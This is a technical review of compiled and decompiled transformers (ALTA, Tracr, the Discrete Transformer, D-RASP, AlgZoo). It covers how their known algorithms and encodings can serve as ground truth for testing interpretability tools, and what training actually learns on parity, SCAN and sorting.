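ALTA has three types of variable, and each can play only certain roles in an attention head:

| Type | Values | Encoding | Query | Key | Value to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | whole numbers in a fixed range | one-hot | yes | yes | yes |
| Set | sets of such numbers | multi-hot | yes | no | no |
| Numerical | real numbers | size of one dimension | no | no | yes |

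Multi-hot encoding represents a set as a vector with a 1 in the dimension for each member. With five positions, the set {0, 1, 2} becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0).

An attention head selects a position if that position's key equals the query or, when the query is a set, belongs to it. ALTA has no other comparisons, but programs can use sets to express them. To attend to "this position and all earlier ones", a program gives position 2 the set {0, 1, 2}, position 3 the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, and so on. Tracr would store this comparison in the head's weights as a truth table, whereas ALTA stores it as sets in the residual stream, where a probe can find them.

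If a head reads a numerical variable, it averages the values at the selected positions. If it reads a categorical variable, it must select exactly one position, or the result is undefined. The interpreter stops with an error if the program then uses the undefined value. Tracr's validator catches the same mistake, but only if the tester runs it.

As in Tracr, a head could compute the running fraction of x's by averaging a numerical `is_x`. But an ALTA program's output has to be categorical, so the MLP would have to convert each fraction into a label before the network could return it.

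ALTA rounds numerical variables into buckets. A compiled MLP has four layers, and the first two convert each numerical variable to a one-hot vector with one dimension per bucket. They do the same for sets, with one dimension for each set that the program lists. The last two layers apply the rules. If all the variables are categorical, as in the parity program above, the network doesn't need the first two layers.

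Suppose the buckets are 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and the residual stream contains 0.34. The boundaries lie halfway between neighboring buckets, at about 0.29 and 0.42. As in Tracr, a steep step tests each boundary, giving 1 above it and 0 below. The number 0.34 is above the first boundary and below the second, so the tests give 1 and 0. Subtracting the second result from the first gives 1 for the middle bucket, and similar sums give 0 for the other two. The one-hot vector is (0, 1, 0), so the rules treat 0.34 as 1/3.

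The residual stream therefore stores a scalar, but the rules treat its buckets as unordered categories, so no rule can use the fact that 1/3 lies between 1/4 and 1/2. A linear probe can read the variable perfectly and still mislead a researcher into thinking the network computes with it as a quantity.

### How ALTA counts

Another parity program counts the 1s in a single layer and then checks whether the count is odd. Its input begins with a START token. The numerical variable `start` is 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else. One head attends equally to START and to every 1 in the input and averages `start`. With $w$ ones, the result is

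$$x = \frac{1}{1+w},$$

the same reciprocal that Tracr uses. The MLP rounds $x$ to a bucket, and a rule for each bucket supplies the parity. Three 1s give $x = 1/4$, for example, and the rule for that bucket sets the parity to 1.

Tracr's sorting network then keeps the count in the residual stream in two forms, as a reciprocal and as a one-hot vector. In ALTA, the one-hot version exists only among the hidden units of the MLP, and the rules clear the reciprocal at the end of the layer, as they do with every variable that a head has written. A tool that examines ALTA's residual stream only between layers will therefore correctly find the parity and no count. The count can be found only between the attention step and the MLP, or inside the MLP.

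The programmer must also list the buckets, whereas Tracr computes them from the program. If the list covers only zero to five 1s, its smallest bucket is 1/6. An input with six 1s gives 1/7, which the network rounds to 1/6 and treats as five. The network therefore answers "odd" for any input with more than five 1s, which is correct by accident about half the time. Anyone who uses such a network as ground truth needs to check the range of the buckets as well as the program.

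For the same reason, a program that computes with numbers grows with the range of numbers it handles. Shaw and colleagues discuss an alternative parity algorithm from earlier work, in which attention heads attend separately to even and odd elements, so the network never calculates a remainder. Apart from the position encodings, its weights stay the same for inputs of any length. In ALTA, however, it would need more rules for longer inputs, because each number would need a bucket. Shaw and colleagues describe this as a current limitation of the language.

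### Changes to the compiler in 2025

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, removed part of this limitation while studying how to measure a transformer's complexity by the length of its shortest description. For one of their proofs, they needed a network that could imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Apart from the vectors for the tape's contents, the number of weights had to stay the same however long the machine ran and however large its numbers became. The compiler used a bucket and a rule for every number, which made this impossible, so they changed it in four ways.

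The first change lets a variable with two values occupy one dimension, as 0 or 1, instead of two. A rule that requires a 1 still has a weight of 1 for that dimension, and a rule that requires a 0 has a weight of −1. The bias must then count only the conditions that require a 1. For example, a rule with the conditions $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ computes $\sigma(a - b)$, which is 1 only when both hold.

Numerical variables no longer need buckets, but a variable without buckets can't be a condition in a rule. Rules can also add a fixed amount to a numerical variable. Under the old scheme, adding 1 to a number between −100 and 100 would have needed a separate rule for each starting value, or about 200 rules. Now a single rule puts a 1 in the second matrix, and the residual stream adds it to any starting value. A second rule subtracts 1.

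Finally, a network can have several outputs, which may be numerical. This lets it return logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The Turing machine writes each logit as a sign and a fraction, and the network assembles it in three steps. For −3/4:

1. The sign is negative, so the network subtracts 1 from a running sum three times. The sum is stored at the START token and ends at −3.
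2. The network marks START and three other positions, four in all.
3. An attention head averages the sum over the marked positions. It is −3 at START and 0 at the others, so the average is −3/4.

If the only other possible answer has a logit of 0, softmax gives this answer a probability of about 32%. The original ALTA, like Tracr, could return only a definite answer.

The method is slow because the network simulates one step of the Turing machine per layer. A logit of 3.14, or 157/50, takes at least 208 layers: one for the sign, 157 for the numerator, one for the separator and 49 for the denominator. Many of these layers are needed only because the network simulates a Turing machine, and a program written for a particular task could add larger amounts at once.

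The running sum is probably the most useful of these additions for testing tools. The network both stores it and uses it as a quantity, so a small increase in the sum raises the logit in proportion. A gradient-based tool should therefore measure its influence correctly, which it can't do with a bucketed variable. But the network can only add to the sum, average it and output it. Rules can't use the sum as a condition, so the network can't do one thing when it is positive and another when it is negative.

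ALTA's weights, like Tracr's, do not work with layer normalization. But Shaw and colleagues wanted to train a 42-layer network on parity, and training failed without some form of normalization. They used the tanh function, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and made another variant of the compiler to suit it. This variant represents categorical variables as "signed one-hot" vectors, with −1 in place of each 0, and uses larger weights to push every value close to −1 or 1, where tanh hardly changes it.

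This works for programs with only categorical variables, but it would not preserve scalars. If the weights magnify values ten times, tanh turns 1/2 into 0.9999 and 1/3 into 0.997, which are almost impossible to distinguish. The variant is still a step towards realism, since it produces a deep, normalized and trainable network that starts with a known algorithm. The weights are also padded with zeros to a larger size, so a tester can check whether a tool leaves the idle dimensions and hidden units out of its explanation.

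### ALTA networks as ground truth

ALTA tells us at least as much about a network's algorithm as Tracr does. A valid program determines what the network does on every input within its stated range, apart from tiny numerical errors in the softmax. ALTA's algorithms are also much richer than Tracr's. The SCAN network maintains a stack, a tree and several pointers over hundreds of layers.

Testing circuit finders is harder. Tracr gives each operation its own head or MLP, so the answer key is a list of components. In ALTA every layer contains the same heads and MLP, so a correct circuit has to specify the layer and position where they act. In the parity network, for example, layer 3 updates only the parity at position 3. A tool that averages over positions can't express such a circuit. Removing a shared weight also affects every layer. The hidden units are a better target because each one implements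 a single rule with known conditions, and a tester can check a tool's description of a unit against those conditions.

ALTA's encodings are exactly known, as in Tracr, and slightly more varied because of the sets and running sums. But none of them are periodic or layered.

ALTA's main weakness is still that its networks are unrealistic. Every variable has its own dimensions, aligned with the axes, and most weights are 0, 1 or −1. As with Tracr, a tool could exploit this regularity, and rotating the residual stream would hide the alignment but not create superposition. The four-layer MLPs and the clipped ReLU are also unusual. The networks are encoders, in which each position can attend to later ones, while most language models are decoders, in which it cannot. Shaw and colleagues say a decoder version would need only small changes to the interpreter and the transformer code, but they did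 not test one. They acknowledge that ALTA shares many of Tracr's limitations and that its networks may not resemble trained ones.

Shaw and colleagues mention using ALTA networks to test interpretability tools only as possible future work, and by late 2026 nobody appears to have published such a test. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of compilers and language models, lists ALTA as an extension of Tracr, but benchmark builders such as Tan and colleagues still use Tracr. Ito, Puri and colleagues also wanted a looped transformer with a known algorithm for *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), but they set its weights by hand.

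The likely reason is that these researchers wanted more realistic weights than ALTA offers and were willing to accept the difficulties of training to get them. *MIB* includes a six-layer network that took 70 hours to train with InterpBench's method on one H100, a high-end AI chip. The same method failed on most of the programs Tan and colleagues tried. A compiler avoids both problems because it needs no training.

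In principle, ALTA programs could also serve as the algorithms in InterpBench's method, which would combine richer programs with more natural weights. A short parity program would be a sensible first test because it needs only seven layers for eight bits. The SCAN parser is probably too complex for now, because the method already fails often on much simpler programs.

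## ALTA programs compared with what training finds

A compiled network is a better test of a tool if training might also produce the same algorithm. If trained transformers handle SCAN without a stack or a parse tree, a tool's success on ALTA's SCAN parser is weak evidence that the tool will work on those transformers. Shaw and colleagues examined what training produces mainly with parity, for which they had written three programs that give the same answers by different methods.

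### Three programs for parity

Two of the programs are the sequential ones described earlier, which complete one position per layer. Sequential (Absolute) finds the position on the left by its number, and Sequential (Relative) by its distance. The third, Sum + Modulo, is the single-layer program in which an attention head stores the count of 1s as a reciprocal and the MLP looks up the parity.

For the string 1, 0, 1, the head in Sum + Modulo outputs 1/3. The programmer's code inverts this, rounds it, subtracts 1 to get the count of 2, and takes the remainder after dividing by 2. The compiler computes the answer for each bucket in advance and stores it as a rule, so the compiled network does none of this arithmetic.

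For strings with up to 20 ones, this takes 31 rules. Probably 10 of them set the parity to 1 for the odd counts and 21 clear the head's output, one for each count from 0 to 20. Sequential (Relative) has seven rules.

### Training on execution traces

End-to-end training gives a network only inputs and correct outputs. Shaw and colleagues also tried trace supervision, which adds the program's intermediate steps. They ran each program in ALTA's interpreter on the training strings and recorded every variable before and after each MLP step. They then trained an MLP to turn the vector of variables before each step into the vector after it, with a little noise added to the input. Everything outside the MLP kept its compiled weights.

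Some programs were harder to learn than others. For Sequential (Relative), Shaw and colleagues used an MLP with two hidden layers of 128 units and 50,000 training steps. For Sum + Modulo, they used four hidden layers of 4,096 units and 400,000 steps. They also changed the program to store the count as a categorical variable, because the MLP had trouble learning parity from a number. This is unsurprising, since strings with 19 and 20 ones give averages of 1/20 and 1/21, which differ by only 0.0024 but require opposite answers. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, which would hide that difference.

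### Minimal versions and two theorems

The second tool requires no training. In the minimal version of a program, removing any rule, or any condition of a rule, would change the result on some training example. In practice, Shaw and colleagues removed the rules that never applied on the training set and reset the starting values for tokens and positions that never occurred in it. They assumed the remaining conditions were all necessary.

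If no training string contains more than one 1, the rule that changes the parity from 1 to 0 never applies. The minimal version of a sequential program therefore lacks that rule and gets the string 11 wrong. But the strings 10 and 11 together use all seven rules of Sequential (Relative), and those rules work for strings of any length.

Two theorems connect minimal programs to training. They concern a loss with two terms:

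$$L(\theta) = \sum_n \lVert f_\theta(z_n) - z_n' \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert \theta \rVert_1 ,$$

where $z_n$ and $z_n'$ are the program's vectors before and after an MLP step, $f_\theta$ is the MLP with weights $\theta$, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The first term measures errors and the second penalises large weights.

- If the rules are not minimal for the training data, the compiled weights are not a strict coordinate-wise local minimum of this loss. In other words, some single weight can change without making the loss worse. For example, if a rule never applies, its hidden unit is always 0, so shrinking the unit's outgoing weights reduces the penalty and causes no errors.
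- If the rules are minimal, the compiled weights are such a minimum. Moving a nonzero weight towards zero by a small $\epsilon$ saves $\alpha\epsilon$ on the penalty but adds at least $\epsilon$ to the errors. Any other change to a single weight raises the penalty and can't reduce the errors, which are already zero.

Both theorems consider only changes to one MLP weight at a time. They also require all of a program's variables to be categorical, so neither strictly applies to the original Sum + Modulo. Most importantly, a minimum can exist without training ever reaching it.

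### The parity experiment

Shaw and colleagues trained on strings of up to 20 bits and tested on strings of 21 to 40. For end-to-end training, they used transformers with all eight combinations of 8 or 40 layers, shared or separate weights, and relative or absolute positions.

| Network | Accuracy up to 20 bits (%) | Accuracy above 20 bits (%) | Accuracy above 20 ones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, all three programs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
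| Traces of Sequential (Relative) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Traces of Sequential (Absolute) | 100 | 52 | 51 |
| Traces of Sum + Modulo | 100 | 78 | 50 |
| End to end, relative positions | 100 | 54–65 | 48–52 |
| End to end, absolute positions | 100 | 49–52 | 50–52 |

The minimal versions correctly predicted the results of trace supervision. Only Sequential (Relative) generalises fully. Minimal Sequential (Absolute) fails on longer strings because it has no values for the new positions. Minimal Sum + Modulo handles a longer string if its number of ones appeared in training, but it has no rule for 21 or more ones.

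According to Shaw and colleagues, the end-to-end networks all behave like minimal Sum + Modulo. The networks with relative positions do so roughly. They generalise somewhat to longer strings but not to more ones, and they give the same answer to every string once the number of ones is well above 20. But the 78% for Sum + Modulo implies that about 56% of the longer strings had 20 ones or fewer, and the best end-to-end network must have been right on only about 75% of those, while the minimal program is right on all of them. The networks with absolute positions were at chance on longer strings, so they resemble Sequential (Absolute) at least as much. Untrained position vectors could cause that failure whatever algorithm the network had learned.

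However, none of the eight learned the seven-rule sequential program in a form that generalises, even though a 40-layer network has enough layers to run it on every test string. Shaw and colleagues conclude that training doesn't favour the program with the fewest rules, and suggest that it favours the one that needs the fewest layers.

In their 2025 follow-up, Shaw and colleagues show that training can fail to find a compiled solution even when that solution scores much better on the training objective. They trained a transformer on parity with an objective that rewards weights with a short description. Compiled weights needed about 870 bits and scored 100% on longer strings. Training from a random start produced weights that needed 2.8 million bits and scored 60%, compared with 56% for ordinary training.

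Later work on standard transformers also found parity unusually hard. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), networks generalised well to longer strings on counting and majority tasks but not on a version of parity. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves an upper bound on parity error that grows exponentially with length when the network answers in one pass, but only linearly when it writes out intermediate steps. The one-pass bound fits the experiments, though an upper bound doesn't prove that the error is that large.

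### Addition and SCAN

ALTA's addition program needs $N+2$ layers for numbers of up to $N$ digits. Its minimal version for a training set of numbers with at most three digits works for numbers of any length. These short sums are therefore enough to specify the algorithm, though a network trained on them might not learn it.

SCAN provides a direct comparison. In its length split, the test commands require longer action sequences than the training commands. The three MCD splits use the same words in training and testing but combine them as differently as possible. The minimal version of ALTA's parser scores 100% on all four splits, so the training data exercise every rule the parser needs.

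Shaw and colleagues also trained transformers end to end, with 2 to 256 encoder layers and the same number of decoder layers. All of them fitted the training set. On the length split, the best scored 11%, and those with 256 layers scored 4–5%. None exceeded 13% on the MCD splits. More layers didn't help and may have hurt slightly. The comparison is imperfect because the compiled parser is an encoder with extra memory tokens, while the trained networks had a separate decoder. Still, a tester who uses the SCAN parser should assume that ordinary training rarely finds anything like it.

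More recent results support this. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improves on supervised training, but accuracy on the length split still falls as outputs get longer. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% on SCAN as a whole for MIRAGE, a system that trains on random grammars and receives SCAN's grammar as an input. Transformers trained directly on SCAN failed on the length split in that study too.

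### Training that does find a sequential algorithm

The training method matters a great deal for parity. A month before ALTA, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, trained a transformer that repeats one block of layers as many times as there are bits in the string. They trained it on strings of up to 20 bits, as in the ALTA experiment, but it was almost perfect on strings of more than 40.

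Shaw and colleagues had also tried sharing weights between layers, but their networks used the same number of layers for every string. Fan and colleagues' method requires the right answer after 12 repeats for a 12-bit string and after 13 for a 13-bit string. A block that processes one more bit on each repeat meets this requirement for every length. The training data must include the number of repeats, but not the intermediate steps.

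Fan and colleagues measured accuracy but did not establish which algorithm the network had learned. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) established this for similar networks in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*. In most of their tasks, which generalise parity, each token is a permutation of a few objects, and the network must report the combined effect of all the permutations so far. They recorded the repeat after which each position's answer stopped changing. On permutations of four objects, when training allowed one repeat per token, the part of the sequence whose answers were final grew by exactly one position per repeat. When training allowed half as many repeats, it grew by two positions per repeat.

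They also replaced the internal state at one position partway through the computation. The damage affected only later positions that the network had not yet completed. This is good causal evidence for a sequential algorithm much like ALTA's. However, the training data contained the correct answer for every prefix, which probably encourages a network to work from left to right.

Success also depended on the random starting weights. On a public benchmark for running parity, Zhang and colleagues trained four networks on 32-bit strings. Two got at least 96% of 128-bit strings completely right, the other two failed at 64 bits, and all four failed at 256 bits. On one of the harder permutation tasks, 8 of 22 networks succeeded.

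Looping alone doesn't ensure that a trained transformer generalizes to deeper nesting. Ito and colleagues trained standard looped transformers on three tasks with expressions nested to depths of 1 and 2. Eight of the nine networks scored at least 97% at depth 2, but scores at depth 3 were between 10% and 61%, even though the networks received the correct depth. The networks may have needed more than two depths to learn a repeatable step, and Fan and colleagues did train on many lengths.

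Training also does not always produce networks that rely on fewer layers, and small changes in the layers' starting scales can reverse the outcome. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 distinct numbers, which one attention layer can do. With equal starting scales for both layers, 26% of the networks came to depend on the second attention layer, while the others worked equally well without it. Raising the second layer's starting scale from 0.01 to 0.013 increased the share that depended on it to 100%, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 reduced the share to zero.

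Both kinds of sorting network were perfect on random lists of the training length, so ordinary testing would not have distinguished them. But only the networks that used both attention layers could sort lists of consecutive numbers. Such lists are rare among short random inputs, but small gaps between numbers become common as lists get longer, and only the networks that used both layers generalised to longer lists. Gatmiry and colleagues found the opposite pattern when the task was to find the smallest number, so using more layers doesn't guarantee better generalisation.

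### The same behaviour with different encodings

Anyone comparing a trained network with a program should choose inputs on which the candidate algorithms give different outputs, as Shaw and colleagues did with strings of more than 20 ones. A match on such inputs is evidence about which algorithm the network uses, but not about how it stores its variables.

The two versions of Sum + Modulo give the same answers for every count they cover, but they encode the count differently. The original passes it to the MLP as a reciprocal, and the version for trace supervision stores it as a category. A yes/no probe for a middle count would work only on the category. A network trained end to end that behaves like either version could use one of these encodings, a curve, or no explicit count at all.

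Zhang and colleagues' networks also differed internally in ways that didn't show in their answers. When the researchers corrupted a completed result, one network on a harder task repaired it almost every time, while the networks they tested on permutations of four objects almost never did. ALTA's sequential parity network would never repair a corrupted result, because its rules don't change the parity of a finished position.

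Trace supervision could produce useful test networks. In the parity experiment, the residual stream keeps ALTA's exact encodings while the MLP's internal weights are learned. A tester would therefore know how each variable is encoded and what its value should be, and would have a more realistic MLP to examine. The program's values are reliable only where the MLP has learned to follow the program, as the failures on inputs with more than 20 ones show. For future work, Shaw and colleagues also propose a looser version that would train all the weights and require only that a linear classifier can read each variable from the residual stream. Those networks would be more natural, but the tester would again have to find out how each variable is stored.

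## Reading programs out of trained networks, early 2026

Fixed rules connect a compiled network or a Transformer Program to its code, so the code is certain to describe the network correctly. Two methods from early 2026 instead train a network, search for a short program that behaves like it, and measure how well the two agree. This program is an explanation found after training, so someone has to test it before using it as ground truth.

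### A transformer whose variables are single numbers

*Weights to Code* presents the Discrete Transformer, which adapts Transformer Programs to continuous numbers. Each variable in its residual stream is a single named number, such as V0 for the input. Each attention head and small MLP appends one number to the stream. As in Transformer Programs, learned gates determine which numbers each head or MLP reads.

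An attention head selects one position and copies a number from it unchanged. To select the position, it compares a query with a key, both of which are single numbers. Plain scalars wouldn't let a query select a middle value, which is why Tracr requires one-hot queries and keys. The Discrete Transformer instead uses piecewise linear encoding, which turns each number into a vector inside the head. The encoding divides the range of the training data into bins, and the network learns a vector for each bin boundary. A number between two boundaries becomes a blend of their vectors, weighted by how close it is to each.

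Suppose the boundaries are 1, 2 and 3, with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The number 2.5 then becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5). A query of 2 scores 1 with a key of 2, 0.5 with a key of 2.5, and 0 with keys of 1 and 3, so the head selects the 2. The residual stream still contains only the raw number, so a probe of the stream will find a scalar but not these vectors.

Each small MLP normally takes two numbers and outputs one. This keeps its function simple enough to write as a formula but makes some tasks harder to learn. A two-layer network failed to learn the parity of the last three bits with two inputs per MLP and succeeded with three, although two-input MLPs in successive layers could in principle compute it. The network's final answer is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the residual stream.

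### From weights to a formula

Extraction has three steps.

1. The researchers test two hypotheses about each attention head: that it always copies from a fixed distance back, or that it copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window. They compare both with the head's choices on validation data.
2. They record the inputs and outputs of each small MLP and run PySR, a program that searches for a simple formula to fit them.
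3. They start from the weighted sum at the output, drop the terms with very small weights, and replace each remaining variable with its definition until only the inputs are left.

Some heads fit neither hypothesis. On the benchmark these turned out to be redundant or to have almost no effect on the answer.

One of the networks computes the XOR of the current bit and the previous one. V0 is the current bit. Two heads both copy the previous bit, as V1 and V2. An MLP then computes V3. With coefficients rounded to two decimals, the extracted code is

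$$V_3 = 3.57\,(V_0 - 0.41)(V_1 - 0.41) - 0.61,$$

$$\text{output} = -0.56\,V_3 + 0.17\,V_0 + 0.07\,V_1 + 0.10\,V_2 .$$

| Bits | V3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| One 0 and one 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 |

Multiplying this out and tidying the coefficients gives $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$, which is exactly XOR for bits. A tester should still keep the untidied code, because the short formula doesn't show that two heads copy the previous bit, so it can't be used to check the circuit that a circuit finder reports. The formula also doesn't show that V3 isn't quite the XOR. V3 has three values, and the direct contributions of the bits make up the difference at the output.

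A formula can also be right on every test input but wrong on other inputs. For one MLP that computes the bitwise AND of two bits, PySR found a formula that divides by the second bit minus 0.52. This works when the bit is 0 or 1. But a common test of a variable's importance replaces it with its average, which is 0.5 for a random bit. If the first bit is 1, the formula then outputs about −5.9. This is an artefact of the search, because the MLP contains no division. A tester can instead plot the MLP directly from its weights, since it has only two inputs and one output.

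### Results on the MIPS tasks

Most of the benchmark's tasks come from earlier work on MIPS, a method for recurrent networks. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network for each task, used an integer autoencoder to convert it into a finite state machine, and distilled the result into Python. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 solved 30, but that result is weak evidence about current language models.

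The Discrete Transformer's programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. They scored 99% on binary addition and 98% on balanced parentheses, but only 67% on dividing binary numbers by 3 and 2% on a simulation of magnetic motion. The comparison leaves out tasks whose rules PySR's standard operators can't express, such as recognising palindromes. MIPS solved 32 tasks in all, so this exclusion apparently removes 11 of its successes.

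The Discrete Transformer's advantage is that it can handle continuous numbers, which a finite state machine can't. On five tasks with continuous numbers, including computing a moving average and the height of a falling object, the typical error of the extracted programs ranged from 0.0000004 to 0.009.

This error seems to measure how far the program's outputs are from the correct answers, although *Weights to Code* treats it as a measure of how faithfully the program reproduces the network. On division by 3, the program's error and the square root of the network's training loss are both 0.469. On magnetic motion, both are about 10.6. If the researchers had compared the program with the network, a faithful program would have had a small error even where the network was wrong. When the error is tiny, the program and the network probably do agree on the test data, but when it is large, nobody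 can tell whether the extraction failed or only the training did.

The tasks that need a running total are also easier than they sound, because the network writes one answer at a time and can read its earlier answers. A head that copies one number can't add up a whole sequence, so the network computes a running sum by adding the next input to its previous answer. It finds that input by copying from nine positions back, which works only because every input has ten numbers. For a running average, the researchers had to bring back soft attention and add averaging to their list of known patterns.

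The architecture gives testers unusual control over the algorithm. A network that outputs the larger of the last two numbers normally uses an MLP to compute $x_{t-1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - x_{t-1})$. When the researchers removed the MLPs, the heads learned to select the larger number and copy it. A tester can therefore get two networks that do the same task by different mechanisms and check whether a tool can distinguish them.

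### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

Extracting programs from the Discrete Transformer is manageable because its architecture is so restricted. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the standard way, and translates each one into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP with softmax attention.

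The first step rewrites the whole network as a program. It begins with two one-hot variables, the token and the position. The network adds their embeddings together, so a first-layer attention score splits into four parts, one for each pairing of token or position in the query with token or position in the key. The part that compares tokens with tokens is

$$t_i\,\big(E\,W_Q W_K^\top E^\top\big)\,t_j^\top ,$$

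where $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the one-hot vectors of the two tokens and $E$ is the embedding matrix. The product in brackets is a table with one entry for each pair of tokens, which gives how strongly one attends to the other. Tracr's truth tables have the same form but contain only ones and zeros. The number of dimensions in the residual stream no longer matters, because the table's size depends only on the vocabulary.

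Later layers work in the same way, with a separate variable for each path by which information can reach them. Layer normalization interferes with this separation because it divides each vector by its own spread, so every path's contribution depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues replace the spread with a learned constant. Decompilation fails if this changes the network's behaviour too much. They prove that if the replacement changes nothing, the program computes exactly the same function as the network.

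A one-layer network with four heads gives a 56-line program, and a four-layer network with four heads per layer gives one with more than 16 million lines. The second step therefore prunes the program. Learned gates switch off connections between whole components, then individual paths, and finally individual query–key tables, while training keeps the output close to the original. Constants replace the paths and components that the gates remove. For finding the most frequent character in a string, pruning reduces both programs to equivalent three-line programs, which average the one-hot tokens and use each token's share of the input as its score.

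Finally, Huang and colleagues try to replace each remaining table and MLP with an operation from a hand-written library, such as "attend to the same token" or "keep only the largest entry". This worked for 34% of the attention tables and 19% of the MLPs. A person has to interpret the rest from plots.

### Which networks they could decompile

Decompilation counts as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the network, at every position that matters, on at least 90% of inputs. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For each task they kept the network that did best on long inputs:

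| Type of task | Accurate on long inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures are parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. Many of the successful programs are easy to understand. The one for copying strings without repeated symbols is an induction head. In the sorting program, each number attends to the smallest number larger than itself, which comes next in the output. This program is simpler than Friedman and colleagues' 300 lines of heuristics, and it doesn't store a count, unlike Tracr's sorting program.

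Huang and colleagues conclude that transformers which generalise to longer inputs often implement simple RASP programs. Generalisation and decompilability are linked, but less closely than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks with different random starts on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 were decompilable, but the two groups were not identical. On one majority task, two networks were decompilable though none generalised. On copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, all ten generalised but only seven were decompilable.

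Failing to extract a program from a network doesn't prove that the network lacks a simple algorithm. Five networks for formal languages worked on long inputs but depended on layer normalization in a way that the method couldn't handle. One of them has a single layer and recognises repetitions of "abab" with perfect accuracy.

Alternatively, networks may fail the test because they behave too erratically on long inputs for any short program to copy. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. When they required a program to match the network only on the short inputs, three of the networks became decompilable. The other three did not, so their mechanisms seem to be complicated even where they give the right answers.

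### Counts as shares of the input

D-RASP has no operation that counts. Its `aggregate` returns a softmax average, so a count appears as a share of the input. The clearest example is a network that reads brackets nested up to four deep and predicts which symbols may come next. Its attention is uniform, so it records what share of the tokens so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and the BOS token. An MLP then permits another opening bracket if

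$$\text{share of "("} - \text{share of ")"} < 4 \times \text{share of BOS}.$$

After "(()", the shares of "(", ")" and BOS are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. After "(()()", they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One bracket is open in both cases, but the difference between the "(" and ")" shares falls from 1/4 to 1/6. There is always exactly one BOS token, so its share serves as the unit for measuring this difference.

Dividing two counts by the same length doesn't change which is larger, so comparisons like this one lose no information. Huang and colleagues build on this to prove that D-RASP computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP, a dialect designed for counting, provided that numbers are rounded, programs don't use positions and the tables meet certain conditions.

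The three kinds of linear probe give different results on these shares. If $o$, $c$ and $s$ are the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and BOS, the number of open brackets is $(o-c)/s$. Linear regression can't do this division, so it fails when lengths vary. A yes/no probe for "fewer than four are open" works at every length because the MLP's condition is linear. A linear classifier with one class per depth also works, because the correct depth always scores highest if class $d$ has the score $d(o-c) - \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 s$. Since the residual stream is a linear function of the program's variables, probes on the network itself should behave similarly, as long as its layer normalization is close to linear.

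Networks trained on the same task can use different encodings. In the networks for depths 2 and 12, attention gives opening and closing brackets different weights, so the stored values are not simple shares.

### Using an extracted program as an answer key

After all the steps, the extracted programs agree with their networks on 95% of inputs on average. This is impressive for networks trained in the standard way, but if a new interpretability tool's results conflict with such a program, either could be wrong. Agreement can also mislead, because Huang and colleagues adapted their pruning from a method for finding circuits, and a circuit finder that misses the same things would tend to confirm their programs.

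A program extracted from a network may not identify the components that carry it out. Ten networks that find the most frequent character yielded seven different pruned graphs but only one program. A tester who wants to know which heads are responsible has to use the graph.

One way to restore certainty is to test tools on the pruned program itself, which is executable and fully known. But each head has to run separately for every path, so the program is no longer an ordinary transformer and much of the realism is lost. The Discrete Transformer is a better option because its wiring is certain by design if the tester fixes every gate at its highest-scoring option. Only the descriptions of the heads and MLPs then need checking.

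### AlgZoo and the standard of full understanding

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, sets a much higher standard for explanations. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest model that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

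For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of running it on examples. One measure is whether this estimate is as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. A stricter measure, surprise accounting, counts in bits everything the explanation leaves to coincidence. For example, checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit to the total, because it could have been either. The explanation counts as a full understanding if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

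The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers and reports the position of the second largest, which is the smaller one. ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four of them, which took 14 bits. The network's decision depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers, with different weights in each of six regions. In four regions, ARC only had to check which weight is larger, which took 4 bits. In the other two, the weights have to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048, which accounts for 22 bits. From this ARC deduced an error rate of one in $2\pi \times 2{,}048$, or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The total of 40 bits is plausibly what training needed to make those weights match.

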